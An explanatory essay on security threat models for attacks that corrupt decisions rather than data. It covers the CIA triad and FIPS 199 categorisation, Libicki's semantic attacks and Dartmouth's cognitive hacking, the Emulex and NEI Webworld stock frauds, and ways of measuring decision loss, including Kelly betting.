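# Security threat models for attacks that target decisions

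## How security frameworks define what they protect

Information security protects information, and the systems that store and process it, from people who have no right to read, change or destroy it, or to block its use. Specialists usually group the work under three objectives, known as the CIA triad: confidentiality, integrity and availability. A decision attack causes harm only when a person, an organisation or an AI agent misinterprets information and acts on it, as when a company pays a false invoice because it looks right. Whether the triad covers such attacks depends on what each objective means and how security teams use the three in practice.

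### What a threat model contains

A threat model states what an organisation wants to protect, from whom, what the attacker can do, and what counts as a loss. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the security standards that US federal agencies follow, classes *threat modeling* in its online glossary as a form of risk assessment that looks at both the attacking and the defending side. According to *What is threat modeling?* in the Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen practitioners, people who build a threat model ask what they are working on, what can go wrong, what they will do about it, and whether they did a good enough job.

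*Cyber Threat Modeling* (Bodeau, McCollum and Fox, 2018), a survey for the US Department of Homeland Security, names four parts that any threat model needs. A threat event is something undesirable that could happen. A threat source is whoever or whatever could cause it. For a human attacker, analysts describe capabilities, intent and choice of targets. A threat scenario is the sequence from source through one or more events to harm, and the consequences are that harm. Analysts can start with the attacker and ask where that attacker might strike, or start with the systems or the most important assets and work back to the threats.

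For example, a company's accounts desk might receive suppliers' invoices by email. The desk compares each invoice with the purchase order and with the supplier's record, which holds the bank account to pay, and then approves it, rejects it or writes back with a question. Once the desk approves an invoice, the payment system sends the money. In a small threat model for this desk, the source is an outsider who wants money, knows which suppliers the company uses and has no password. The feared event is a change to a bank account number in a supplier's record. In the scenario, the outsider uses a stolen password to change the number, and the desk then approves the supplier's next genuine invoice. The consequence is a payment to the outsider.

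A person or an AI agent may staff the invoice desk. An AI agent is a system that reads information, chooses actions and carries them out with tools. It is built on a language model, a program trained to take in and produce text. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes the minimum as one generative model plus "scaffolding" software, which gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions. The tools there would let the model look up a purchase order, email a supplier and release a payment, perhaps with nobody watching.

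### The three properties in US law

Congress defined the three properties in Title 44 of the U.S. Code (*Public Printing and Documents*). The current text dates from 2014 and keeps, almost word for word, the older definitions that NIST had quoted in its main standard on the subject, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), better known as FIPS 199. NIST followed each definition with a short description of what counts as a loss of that property.

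Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", including protecting personal privacy and proprietary information. A loss of confidentiality is the unauthorised disclosure of information. At the invoice desk, for example, a former employee whose account nobody closed logs in and copies the suppliers' bank details and negotiated prices. Nothing on the system changes, and the invoices still go out for payment.

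Congress defined integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", and included non-repudiation and authenticity. Non-repudiation means that someone who sent a message or approved a payment cannot later deny it. Authenticity means that information is genuine and comes from the source it claims. NIST defines a loss of integrity more narrowly, as unauthorised modification or destruction of information. Specialists have long disagreed about how much integrity covers. A typical breach is the one in the threat model above, where an intruder replaces a supplier's account number and the company's next payment goes to the wrong account.

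Availability means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information", and it is lost when that access or use is disrupted. For example, an attacker encrypts the invoice folder on the last working day of the month and demands a ransom. The desk cannot approve any invoices, so suppliers go unpaid.

All three breaches work the same way whether a clerk or an AI agent does the job. The list has varied a little over the years. One section of the U.S. Code (2012), since repealed, included authentication as a fourth item.

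### From a rating to a set of controls

Security teams use these definitions to decide how much protection each kind of information needs. Bodeau and colleagues describe the reasoning behind these decisions, in which an attack causes a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and analysts then translate that loss into effects on the organisation, its customers or its whole sector.

FIPS 199 turns the translation into a procedure. An agency first sorts its information into types, such as medical, financial or investigative. For each type it asks how much harm a loss of each property would do, and it answers low, moderate or high. Low stands for a limited adverse effect, such as minor financial loss. Moderate stands for a serious effect: the organisation can still perform its primary functions, but much less effectively. High stands for a severe or catastrophic one, in which the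 organisation can no longer perform at least one of those functions, or someone may die. The agency writes the result as a security category:

SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

An agency may enter "not applicable" for confidentiality because some information, such as the text of a public website, is not secret. NIST does not allow that entry for integrity or availability.

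A computer system usually holds several types of information. For each property, the system takes the highest rating given to any of those types, which NIST calls the high water mark. In one of NIST's worked examples, a contracting office runs a system for large purchases. Its sensitive contract information rates moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability, while its routine administrative information rates low on all three. The system therefore gets the same ratings as the contract information.

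The invoice desk might be rated differently. Suppose the company rates its supplier records moderate for confidentiality, low for availability, and high for integrity, since one altered account number can divert a year of payments. It rates incoming invoices low for confidentiality and moderate for both integrity and availability. The high water mark for the desk is then moderate for confidentiality, high for integrity and moderate for availability, a combination that neither type of information has by itself.

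These ratings apply to information. NIST acknowledged in a footnote that running programs also need protection and could have their own categories. It left them out "in the interest of simplification", assuming that the ratings of the information already give a suitable worst-case rating for the system.

The category is the starting point for choosing security controls, or safeguards (NIST, 2004). For the invoice desk, a high integrity rating would be a reason to let only two named people edit bank details, require both to approve each edit, and keep a log that neither can erase. The moderate availability rating might justify little more than a daily backup.

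NIST is extending the same method to AI. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) described a planned series of "overlays", sets of controls fitted to a particular use, for generative and predictive systems and for single agents and groups of agents. Each was to address risks to training, deployment and outputs, focusing on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. (NIST renamed the project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* in October 2026, after an executive order on the government's terminology.) NIST's request for information on agents lists the risk that a model nobody has tampered with may still behave in ways that threaten any of these three properties. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement among respondents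 that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity remain relevant to agents but will need adapting.

### Why authorisation matters to all three

The idea behind the triad predates the statute. In *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, a report for the US Naval Research Laboratory, Landwehr (1981) wrote that information in an automated system needs protection from unauthorised disclosure, unauthorised modification and unauthorised withholding, usually called denial of service. These threats correspond to confidentiality, integrity and availability respectively. In *Cognitive Hacking*, on attacks that work by changing what users believe and do, Cybenko, Giani and Thompson (2003) still gave Landwehr's list as the traditional definition of security.

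Landwehr was writing about military systems when computers were replacing paper and safes. Unlike a safe, a computer shared by several people is not passive. Landwehr's example was a program that displays a document to one user while secretly copying it for the program's author. If the author has no clearance for the document, security has failed, even though the user saw exactly what they asked for.

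Each of Landwehr's threats begins with the word "unauthorized", as did those in previous versions. Six years earlier, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out the same three violations and credited the grouping to security specialists such as Anderson. They explained that release, modification or denial of use is unauthorized when it happens "contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information", and warned that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system.

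Whether an act is a breach depends on whether the person doing it is authorised. An outsider who uses a stolen password to change a supplier's account number causes a loss of integrity, but the same change is routine upkeep when the employee in charge of supplier records makes it at the supplier's request. Similarly, a competitor who opens the price list is stealing, while a clerk may open it as part of the job.

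Current definitions still depend on permission. NIST defines a threat as anything that could harm an organisation through an information system by unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service. US federal law defines an incident as an event that jeopardises confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority". It also counts violations of law, security policies or acceptable-use policies as incidents, so an organisation can widen the definition for itself by writing stricter policies.

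Landwehr did not offer the list as a definition for every system, and held that designers must first decide exactly what "secure" means for their own needs. For a private company, that might mean keeping its accounts secret. Saltzer and Schroeder gave a reason for taking a broad view at that stage. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so proving that a system meets it would require showing that the designers had anticipated every possible threat.

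### Data integrity and system integrity

Of the three properties, integrity has the least settled meaning. NIST's *integrity* entry lists about two dozen definitions from the agency's own publications. Many repeat the statute, while others define the narrower idea of data integrity, which means that nobody has altered or destroyed data without authority since it was created, sent or stored. NIST's *system integrity* entry describes a system that performs its intended function unimpaired, free from unauthorised manipulation, whether deliberate or accidental.

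In *Integrity in Automated Information Systems*, a report for the US National Computer Security Center, Mayfield, Roskos and colleagues (1991) distinguished data integrity, which concerns the objects that a system processes, from systems integrity, which concerns how the system behaves in its environment. They had given up on a single definition of integrity because years of attempts had produced no consensus.

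Data integrity and system integrity can each fail without the other. If an intruder changes an account number in a supplier's record, only data integrity fails, because the payment software still works as designed when it sends money to the new account. If the intruder leaves the records alone and rewrites the software to skip the comparison with the purchase order, only system integrity fails. If an AI agent approves the payments, a failure of system integrity could be as small as an edit to the agent's settings that raises its approval limit from $5,000 to $50,000.

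### The four steps of a decision

The invoice desk's job is to make decisions, each in four steps. Information arrives (input). The clerk or agent works out what it means (interpretation), chooses one of the available options (choice), and does something that takes effect in the world (action). The table shows these steps for an invoice for forty office chairs at $300 each and marks where the official definitions apply.

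| Step | At the invoice desk | What the three properties mention |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's record reach the desk | All three: who may see the documents, whether anyone has improperly changed them, whether they arrive in time |
| Interpretation | The clerk or agent concludes that the supplier delivered forty chairs and that the company owes $12,000 | Not named |
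| Choice | The clerk or agent approves, and does not reject or query the invoice | Not named |
| Action | The payment order goes to the bank | All three again, because the order is itself information; non-repudiation also keeps the approver from denying the approval |

Availability comes closest to the two middle steps, because it covers the "use" of information as well as access to it. It secures the opportunity to use information in a timely and reliable way, but it doesn't cover how well someone then reads an invoice, for example.

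It is harder to say whether system integrity covers decisions, and the answer depends on whether a clerk or an AI agent makes them. Mayfield and colleagues observed that a conventional information system often processes information "for human users to interpret", whereas an embedded system, such as the computer that keeps an aircraft stable, mostly acts on sensor data by itself. When a clerk handles invoices, the clerk does the interpreting and choosing, and the system whose intended function needs protecting is the software the clerk uses. An AI agent that replaces the clerk makes both steps part of the system, whose intended function is then to read invoices and decide which ones to pay.

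## What counts as an attack on a decision

An outsider can steal a supplier's payments by emailing the invoice desk that the supplier has changed banks. The theft works if the employee in charge of supplier records believes the email and enters the new account number. The outsider doesn't need a password to the supplier's record, because the employee has permission to change it. Security writers have described attacks like this since the mid-1990s, mostly as "semantic attacks" or "cognitive hacking". They have not agreed on whether the victim must be a person, or on where ordinary persuasion ends and an attack begins.

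### Libicki's semantic attacks

The older name, "semantic attack", comes from Martin Libicki, a researcher at the US National Defense University. His *The Mesh and the Net* (1994) divided attacks on civilian computer networks into three levels. A physical attack strikes the switches, wires and databases. A syntactic attack crashes the network by disabling its operating logic. A semantic attack inserts false statements into the network as if they were real. Libicki wrote that semantic attacks might in practice be the most dangerous and physical attacks the least, the reverse of how a casual observer would rank them.

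The victims in Libicki's examples were mostly programs. He expected borrowers to use software that would query a thousand banks at once, and banks to answer with software too. In one example, a bank's automated loan officer receives a flood of applications, many asking for the loan to be paid into the "People's Bank of the Third World", which is not on the list of registered banks. The program relaxes its rule about unlisted banks to win the business. But the applications are fake, and the People's Bank is a front for illegal arms deals. The front receives real money within seconds because thousands of other loan programs received the same traffic and responded the same way.

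In another of his examples, invented case reports make a new drug look safer and more effective than it is. The medical network recommends it more often, and real patients suffer the side effects. Both systems adjust their behaviour to the data they receive, so anyone who can supply enough of it can steer them. An attacker could also first send a bank's program a thousand different cases and work out its rules from the answers. Libicki thought software would do this better than a human fraudster because it shows no emotion and doesn't fear punishment.

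A year later Libicki (1995), in *What Is Information Warfare?*, explained how semantic attacks differ from hacking. Hackers make a system fail, whereas a system under semantic attack keeps running and its users believe it is working correctly, but it gives "answers at variance with reality". If the users notice, the attack has failed. Libicki did not think the danger was close. Few systems like his loan officer existed, and he expected that by the time they became common, designers would have added digital signatures, which show who sent a message, and enough human oversight to catch data that a computer would accept but a person would not.

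### The Emulex hoax

Five years later, Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student using email, showed how well the same method worked on people. In August 2000 he sold short 3,000 shares of Emulex, a Californian data-storage company, at an average of $80. He had borrowed the shares and would profit if he could buy replacements for less. But by 24 August the price had risen above $113, and he was down about $97,000.

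The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, sued him a week later. According to the SEC (2000), Jakob used a computer at his college on the evening of the 24th to email Internet Wire, a press release distributor that had employed him until recently. Using an alias, he said he was acting for Emulex and told Internet Wire to issue the attached release. The release falsely stated that the SEC was investigating Emulex's accounts, that the chief executive had resigned, and that the company would restate its latest profit as a loss.

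Internet Wire published the release at 9:30 the next morning. At 10:13 a news service ran a headline based on it. In the next 16 minutes, 2.3 million Emulex shares changed hands and the price fell by almost $61. Emulex told Nasdaq that the release was fake, and Nasdaq stopped trading in the shares at 10:29. Trading resumed later that day, and the shares closed at $105.75.

Accounts of the fall differ mainly in the starting price they use. Press reports measured it from the previous day's close, $113 to $43, and put the lost market value at about $2.5 billion. The SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) started from $103.94, the price at the beginning of those 16 minutes, and gave $2.2 billion. Most of that value had returned by the end of the day, but investors who had sold near the bottom still lost millions of dollars in total.

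Jakob made over $54,000 by closing his short sale just before the halt. He then bought 3,500 shares at the depressed price and sold them the following Monday for a further profit of more than $186,000. A judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison. In the SEC's civil case, a court also made him hand over about $353,000 and pay a penalty of $102,642.

Internet Wire chose to publish Jakob's release, the news services chose to repeat it, and investors chose to sell, all because they read it and believed it was genuine. Jakob did not break into any computer at Internet Wire, the news services or the exchange.

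### Schneier's third wave

Seven weeks after the hoax, the security specialist Bruce Schneier used it to argue in *Semantic Attacks* (2000) that network attacks were entering a third wave. He took the three levels from Libicki and arranged them in time. The first wave was physical, and engineers had learned to survive it by building networks that did not depend on any one machine. The second was syntactic and exploited flaws in software and cryptography. The third would consist of semantic attacks, Libicki's phrase, which Schneier applied to people by describing "attacks that target the way we, as humans, assign meaning to content".

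Schneier thought semantic attacks would be even more serious against computers than against people, because a program usually receives far less information than a person making the same decision and cannot request more when something looks odd. For example, in the Emulex case, the people who lost the most had left preprogrammed orders to sell.

Schneier disagreed with Libicki about defences. He dismissed digital signatures, authentication and integrity checks as "cryptographic magic wands" that would not be enough. The Emulex case is weak support for that view, because Internet Wire had checked neither the origin of the release nor its contents, and a check on its origin could have exposed Jakob. A stock fraud from the previous year supports Schneier better, because the perpetrators did not need to pose as a real company.

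### NEI Webworld

In November 1999 two recent graduates of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and an associate bought almost all the shares of NEI Webworld, a bankrupt company that had sold off its assets that May. They paid between 5 and 17 cents a share. According to Cybenko and colleagues, they then opened many accounts on internet message boards from a computer in a UCLA library and posted more than 500 messages, none of which mentioned the bankruptcy. The messages claimed that another company was about to take NEI over and that the shares would reach $5 to $10. The men used other accounts to pose as the buyer, a wireless telecommunications company that did not exist.

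The share price rose from $0.13 to $15 in less than a day, and the men sold in stages as it climbed. One morning the shares opened at $8, passed $15 by 9:45 and had fallen to $0.25 by 10:14, by which time the men had sold all of theirs. The SEC (1999) put their trading profits at $364,000, and the SEC (2001) reported prison sentences for two of them.

Anyone could post on those boards, so even perfect digital signatures would have confirmed only that each account had written its own messages. Thompson and Guillory (2025), in *The history of the semantic hacking project and the lessons it teaches*, attribute the fraud's success to a false impression of urgency and independent corroboration. Three men posed as many strangers, and readers believed that those strangers had reached the same view separately.

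### The Semantic Hacking Project

Thompson knew the NEI case from his own research. He belonged to the Semantic Hacking Project, one of the first organised attempts to study attacks on meaning, which ran from 2001 to 2003 at Dartmouth College's Institute for Security Technology Studies. In his history, he names two other members, Annarita Giani and the engineer George Cybenko, and credits Cybenko with leading the project. But Cybenko (2004) names Thompson as the leader in *Sylvanus Thayer Fellowship*, a report to the US Air Force. Thompson had spent his career on document retrieval, much of it at a legal publisher, and had come to Dartmouth on a fellowship that retrained scientists to work on protecting infrastructure.

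The project first defined its subject narrowly. Cybenko's report describes a semantic attack as one in which the attacker modifies electronic information so that the result is wrong but looks right. Jakob and the NEI group wrote new text and sent it to places that accepted new text, without modifying anything. In their papers, the Dartmouth researchers instead used the term cognitive hacking and defined it by what the victim does.

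Cybenko, Giani and Thompson first distinguished autonomous attacks from cognitive ones at a workshop in May 2002, in *Cognitive Hacking and the Value of Information*. An autonomous attack happens entirely inside computers and networks. In their example, a flaw in old versions of Microsoft's web server let an intruder take control and download files of credit card numbers without any user doing anything. A cognitive attack succeeds only if users change their behaviour, so the attacker manipulates how they see reality.

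The researchers also divided cognitive attacks into overt and covert. In an overt attack, the attacker makes no effort to hide the attack. During an election campaign in 2001, for instance, vandals replaced the Israeli politician Ariel Sharon's website with slogans against him. In a covert attack, the attacker spreads false or misleading information and needs it to pass as genuine. The researchers expected covert attacks to do more damage, although defacements were far more common.

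In September 2001 an intruder edited a news story on Yahoo's site to make it seem that a programmer charged with crimes faced the death penalty. A careful reader would soon have become suspicious, but Cybenko and colleagues pointed out that a subtler edit could have fooled anyone who had not read a better account elsewhere.

The project produced mostly concepts, including a list of possible countermeasures, one of which became a working prototype. Thompson and Guillory link the project to a 2014 symposium on "social hacking and cognitive security" and to 2017 congressional testimony that made the phrase "cognitive security", meaning the protection of judgement from deliberate manipulation, familiar to national security specialists.

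### Four conditions

Libicki defined semantic attacks by their result, a working system that gives wrong answers. Schneier defined them by their target, and the Dartmouth group defined cognitive hacking by the part the victim plays. None of these alone separates a fraudulent email from a break-in that changes a database, since both can leave a system running normally while people act on false information. A decision attack meets four conditions:

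1. The input reaches the decision-maker by a channel that the attacker is allowed to use.
2. The attacker breaks no access control, which means getting past no password, permission or other barrier that protects the system.
3. The harm passes through a choice that a person, an organisation or an AI agent makes because of a wrong interpretation.
4. The attacker intends to bring about that choice by means of that wrong interpretation.

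The first two conditions often go together, but either can fail alone. An attacker who types database commands into a public web form and makes the site release its customer list has used a permitted channel but defeated an access control. A visitor who slips a forged delivery note into an unlocked tray reserved for warehouse staff has defeated no control but was not allowed to use the tray.

A false belief alone does not satisfy the third condition. On 7 October 2001, a false report that the singer Britney Spears had died in a car crash topped the list of most popular stories on CNN's real website, after a prank that used an imitation of the site. More than 150,000 people viewed the fake page within 12 hours. They were misled, but the prank counts as an attack on a decision only if some of them did something harmful as a result.

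Both stock frauds meet all four conditions. Internet Wire accepted releases by email, and anyone could post on the message boards. Jakob lied about who he was, but he did not use Emulex's password or alter anything Emulex had written. In both cases the losses came from trades investors chose to make because they had the facts wrong, as the fraudsters had planned.

These four conditions cover only part of what the Dartmouth group called cognitive hacking. One of the group's definitions begins with gaining access to a computer system or breaking into it, although the group went on to include frauds that need no break-in. The defacement of Sharon's site and the edited Yahoo story are cognitive hacks but not decision attacks, because both depended on unauthorised changes. The conditions are wider in one way, because the victim can be an AI agent.

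### Hard cases

The table applies the conditions to six cases near the boundary.

| Case | Permitted channel | Access controls intact | Harm through a misled choice | Intent to mislead | Decision attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for a password | Yes | No, once the attacker logs in | Only the first step | Yes | No |
| Advertising | Yes | Yes | If it misleads a buyer who then loses by it | Varies | Sometimes |
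| A short seller's true report | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| An honest error | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A true but selective leak | Usually | Depends on how the leaker got the material | Yes | Yes | Yes, as regards the readers |
| A falsified sensor reading | Unclear | Depends on the method | If someone interprets the reading | Yes | Depends on the method |

In phishing, the attacker tricks someone into handing over a secret, usually by email. In one case, customers of the payment service PayPal received a message saying that the company had lost their username and password and asking them to enter both on a website, which belonged to the attackers. The attackers then allegedly used the accounts to buy things on eBay. The customers made a bad decision, but it only gave the attackers access to the accounts. The money was lost through unauthorized logins, which are a familiar kind of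 breach.

The Dartmouth group was inconsistent about whether tricking people into revealing their passwords counts. In the workshop paper, Cybenko and colleagues excluded tricks that obtain passwords for use in an autonomous attack, which they called social engineering, but in the later chapter they listed the PayPal emails among their examples of covert cognitive hacking. The earlier position is more useful for a threat model because a company can stop a stolen password from working, for instance by requiring a second proof of identity at login. If the same email instead persuaded the customer to send the money directly, it would be a decision attack, and the second proof of identity would not help.

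A short seller who publishes a true report that investors understand is not attacking their decisions, even though the seller, like Jakob, has bet on a fall, publishes bad news and profits when other people sell. The investors sell because they have learned something relevant. Shareholders lose money, but nobody has been misled into a worse choice. In a discussion of how information can be used to manipulate markets, Thompson and Guillory bring up Hindenburg Research, a firm whose reports on suspected fraud and mismanagement often set off large sales of a company's shares. They grant that such work may serve a regulatory purpose, but attribute its success to control over the timing of the story and to knowing more than the market does. Neither of these advantages makes a report an attack. A report would be an attack if it included a false claim, made knowingly to drive the price down.

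An honest error differs from an attack only in intent. A supplier who types $21,000 instead of $12,000 on an invoice can cost a careless customer $9,000. Jakob's attack in the Emulex hoax included honest errors by news services, which repeated his false statements and helped cause the losses without wishing anyone harm. A clerk usually cannot tell whether a wrong invoice is a mistake or an attempted theft, and a company has reason to guard against both. Intent matters more when the company has to predict what comes next, because an attacker may study the company's response and try again with a better invoice, while a supplier who made a typing error will not.

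A leak can mislead even if every word in it is true. Suppose a supplier's rival publishes a genuine email in which the supplier admits to a late delivery, but withholds the next one, which reports that everything has arrived. A customer reads the first email and cancels its contract. If the rival stole the emails, the theft was a loss of confidentiality. The deception is a separate act, and it would have worked just as well if the rival had obtained the emails honestly. Thompson and Guillory go further and write that cognitive attacks succeed "not by hiding or falsifying data" but by steering how people understand it. That describes the selective leak fairly well, except that the rival hid the second email, but it does not fit their own main example, NEI Webworld, in which the men invented a buyer and concealed a bankruptcy.

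Libicki illustrated falsified sensor readings with a nuclear reactor that shuts itself down when it detects the first signs of an earthquake. An attacker who breaks into the network and rewrites the readings has violated data integrity, so the attack fails the second condition. An attacker who shakes the ground beside the instruments has changed no data. The instruments correctly report the shaking, and the mistake is interpreting it as an earthquake. The idea of permission is hard to apply here because a seismometer accepts any movement that reaches it, although the attacker may have had to climb a fence to get close.

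It is also unclear who makes the decision. An engineer or AI agent who reads the instruments and orders the shutdown makes a decision that can be attacked, but a circuit that trips at a fixed threshold doesn't interpret anything. The preprogrammed sell orders in the Emulex case raise the same difficulty. When the shares fell below $90, a program set to sell at that point acted on an accurate price. The investor made the mistake of assuming, when placing the order, that a fall of that size would mean something about the company. For both the reactor and the stock market, it makes most sense to treat whoever set the rule as the decision-maker, and the attack as exploiting a choice they made in advance.

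### Where the line stays disputed

Advertising is the hardest of the six. Cybenko and colleagues wanted to count false posts that move a share price as cognitive hacking, but not advertising, and they conceded that the line between the two "is a difficult one to distinguish". They regarded both as perception management, in which they also included propaganda and education. Elsewhere they proposed that activities on the web are cognitive hacking if they violate the norms of communication or commerce. The difficulty is then deciding which norms apply, and sellers and their customers may disagree about that.

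US law offers a partial answer. The Lanham Act, a trademark statute, allows lawsuits over advertising that misrepresents the nature, characteristics, qualities or origin of goods. Selling chipboard chairs as oak would break that rule. It would also meet all four conditions for a decision attack if a buyer paid the price of oak. An advertisement that calls the chairs the most comfortable in the world would probably do neither, because few buyers would take it as a fact. Advertisements that are true word by word but leave a false impression fall in between. They work like the selective leak, and there is no obvious reason to judge them differently just because they are common.

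A case from the same period is harder to classify. A 15-year-old bought blocks of shares and then praised them on message boards in the style of a late-night television advertisement, calling them dirt cheap and about to explode. Cybenko and colleagues report that he made $800,000 in six months and that the SEC eventually let him keep part of it, which they take as a sign that his legal guilt was unclear. Much of what he wrote was prediction, which readers could discount as they would any sales talk. But he also made it appear that 200 different people had posted the same message, which was a false statement of fact about how much support the prediction had. This puts his campaign much closer to NEI Webworld than to advertising.

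Another way to draw the boundary is by consent. The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy, a draft catalogue of attack methods, refers to manipulating a system's capacity to process information "without informed consent". This test works well for some cases, such as poker. Players agree to be bluffed, so a bluff is not an attack even though it is meant to cause a costly mistake. But few people give informed consent to the advertisements they see, so if consent were the only test, much ordinary marketing would count as an attack even if it misled no one and did no harm.

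Sincere propagandists fit awkwardly into a definition that requires intent. Cybenko and colleagues noted that people who spread propaganda may believe it themselves and still distort it to make it as persuasive as possible. Someone who believes a false rumour about a bank and urges everyone to withdraw their savings wants to influence a choice but does not mean to mislead. Under the four conditions, that person has made an honest error. Anyone who started the rumour knowing it was false is an attacker, and may have counted on sincere people to pass it on.

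Recent work has not settled the terms. Rushing and Xu's *Characterising Cyber Cognitive Attacks* offers a new definition, drawn from a case study based on 100 references. *Cognitive Hacking and the Evolution of Semantic Attacks* (2026), a literature review, describes cognitive hacking as an attack on human perception and decision-making and places it "squarely within" Libicki's idea of a semantic attack, although most of the victims in Libicki's own examples were software.

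The Dartmouth group was more careful about that difference and left misinformation aimed at software agents for future work, although one of its examples already involved a program. Website owners put white text on a white background, which search engines could read but visitors could not see, to make their pages rank higher. The researchers called the search engine the primary target and the person searching the ultimate one. It is hard to see why a fraud should change category when a program does the reading. Invented applicants fooled Libicki's hypothetical loan officer, much as invented enthusiasts fooled NEI's investors. In each case, the victim took the crowd's interest as evidence of what something was worth.

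## How a decision is corrupted and how to measure the loss

A clerk deciding what to do about an invoice needs correct beliefs about the facts, a sense of how much each outcome matters, a full list of possible responses, and enough time to think. An attacker can interfere with any of these. The harm depends on whether the interference changes the clerk's choice and on how much worse the new choice is.

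### Four routes to a bad choice

The most familiar way to corrupt a decision is to change what the victim believes about the facts. For example, an attacker bills a company for forty office chairs it never received and attaches a forged delivery note. The clerk concludes that the chairs arrived and pays $12,000.

An attacker can also change how much an outcome seems to matter. Suppose the invoice for the chairs offers a $600 discount for payment by Friday. The attacker can write that the company will save $600 by paying on time, or that it will lose $600 by paying late. The terms are identical, but people tend to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, so the second wording gives the clerk a stronger motive to pay before the warehouse has confirmed the delivery. *An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security* (Huang and Zhu, 2023) lists this effect, which psychologists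 call framing, among the biases that attackers can exploit.

An attacker can also change which options the victim sees. If the attacker emails to ask whether the company would rather pay by bank transfer today or by card tomorrow, both answers lead to payment. The clerk can still reject or query the invoice, but might not think to.

Finally, an attacker can use up the victim's attention or time. On the last working day of the month, the attacker sends the desk 300 trivial invoices and questions. A clerk who usually spends ten minutes on an invoice now has about one minute for each, and approves the false invoice among them without opening the purchase order.

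Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework*, derived a similar list from a model of human judgement. They added attacks on the credibility of truthful sources, such as persuading the clerk that the warehouse's records are out of date. This is also a way of changing beliefs about the facts, because the clerk then ignores correct evidence that no chairs arrived. Real frauds often combine several routes. A fake deadline, for instance, makes delay seem worse and leaves less time to check.

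### Decision loss

Decision loss is the value of the best available choice minus the value of the choice made, both judged by the true facts:

L = V(a*, s) − V(a, s)

Here *s* stands for the true facts, *a* for the choice the victim made, and *a** for the available choice with the highest value given those facts. If the invoice for the chairs is false, rejecting it is worth $0 and paying it is worth −$12,000, so a clerk who pays causes a decision loss of $12,000. A clerk who spends $50 worth of time querying the invoice and then rejects it causes a loss of $50.

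The attacker's profit is a poor guide to this figure. In the Emulex hoax, for example, investors lost far more than Jakob gained.

Decision loss also relies on hindsight. Even without an attacker, a careful clerk will sometimes reject a genuine invoice because the evidence looks bad, so to measure the damage from an attack, a company has to compare its average decision loss with and without the attack.

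### Why small shifts in belief matter only near a threshold

Suppose that wrongly rejecting a genuine $12,000 invoice costs the company $3,000 in late fees and goodwill, and that the clerk can only pay or reject, not query. If the clerk thinks the invoice is genuine with probability *p*, the expected loss from paying is (1 − *p*) × $12,000 and the expected loss from rejecting is *p* × $3,000. These are equal when *p* is 0.8, so the clerk should pay if *p* is higher and reject if it is lower.

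The table shows what happens when an attacker raises the clerk's confidence in a false invoice.

| Clerk's belief that the invoice is genuine | Choice before | Choice after | Loss due to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.30 to 0.70 | Reject | Reject | $0 |
| Rises from 0.78 to 0.82 | Reject | Pay | $12,000 |
| Rises from 0.85 to 0.99 | Pay | Pay | $0 |

A shift of 40 percentage points does no harm here, while a shift of four points costs $12,000. Surveying how far a false message moved people's beliefs therefore isn't enough to measure the harm it did. An attacker also has reason to find the threshold, as Libicki's attacker does with the bank's loan program.

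An attacker can move the threshold without changing the belief by changing the perceived value of outcomes. If the clerk comes to feel that a wrongful rejection would be as bad as losing $8,000, the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.6. A clerk who is still 70% sure that the invoice is genuine will now pay it.

### A bettor with the wrong chances

Some decisions have no sharp threshold. Investors and gamblers choose how much to stake, so any change in their beliefs slightly alters the amount. Cybenko and colleagues analysed such decisions using J. L. Kelly's 1956 horse-race model, which he developed from information theory.

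In this model, a gambler bets all their money on every race and divides it among the horses. Horse *i* wins with probability p_i. The gambler puts a share b_i of the money on it, and the bookmaker pays o_i dollars per dollar bet if it wins. A win for horse *i* therefore multiplies the gambler's money by b_i o_i. Over many races, the money grows at the average rate

W = Σ p_i log(b_i o_i)

With base-2 logarithms, W is measured in bits per race. In the long run, the money doubles with each race if W is +1 and halves if W is −1.

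Whatever the odds, the gambler does best by betting b = p, giving each horse a share of the money equal to its chance of winning. Georgia Tech's lecture notes *Log-Optimality, Kelly Betting, and Universal Portfolios* (2026) give a short proof that splits W into two sums. The gambler cannot affect the sum that contains the odds, and the other, Σ p_i log b_i, is largest when b = p.

Suppose there are two horses with equal chances and odds of 2 each. A gambler who knows the chances bets half on each horse and always gets back exactly what they staked, so W is 0. An attacker then convinces the gambler that the first horse wins 90% of the time. The gambler puts 0.9 of the money on that horse and 0.1 on the other, and expects a growth rate of

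0.9 log₂(1.8) + 0.1 log₂(0.2) ≈ +0.53 bits per race

But each horse still wins half the races, so the actual rate is

0.5 log₂(1.8) + 0.5 log₂(0.2) ≈ −0.74 bits per race

Each win for the first horse multiplies the money by 1.8, and each win for the second multiplies it by 0.2. A starting $1,000 becomes $360 after one win each and about $6 after five wins each. The gambler had expected the first horse to win nine of those ten races, which would have turned the $1,000 into nearly $40,000.

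The decision loss per race is the best possible growth rate minus the actual one. The odds cancel in this subtraction, which leaves

D(p‖b) = Σ p_i log(p_i / b_i)

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares the true chances with the ones the gambler believes in, and equals 0.74 bits. Because the best possible growth rate was zero, the gambler's actual rate is the negative of this loss, −0.74 bits.

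The loss rises much faster than the error. A gambler who believes 0.55 instead of 0.5 loses only 0.007 bits per race. The error in the main example is eight times as large and causes about a hundred times the loss.

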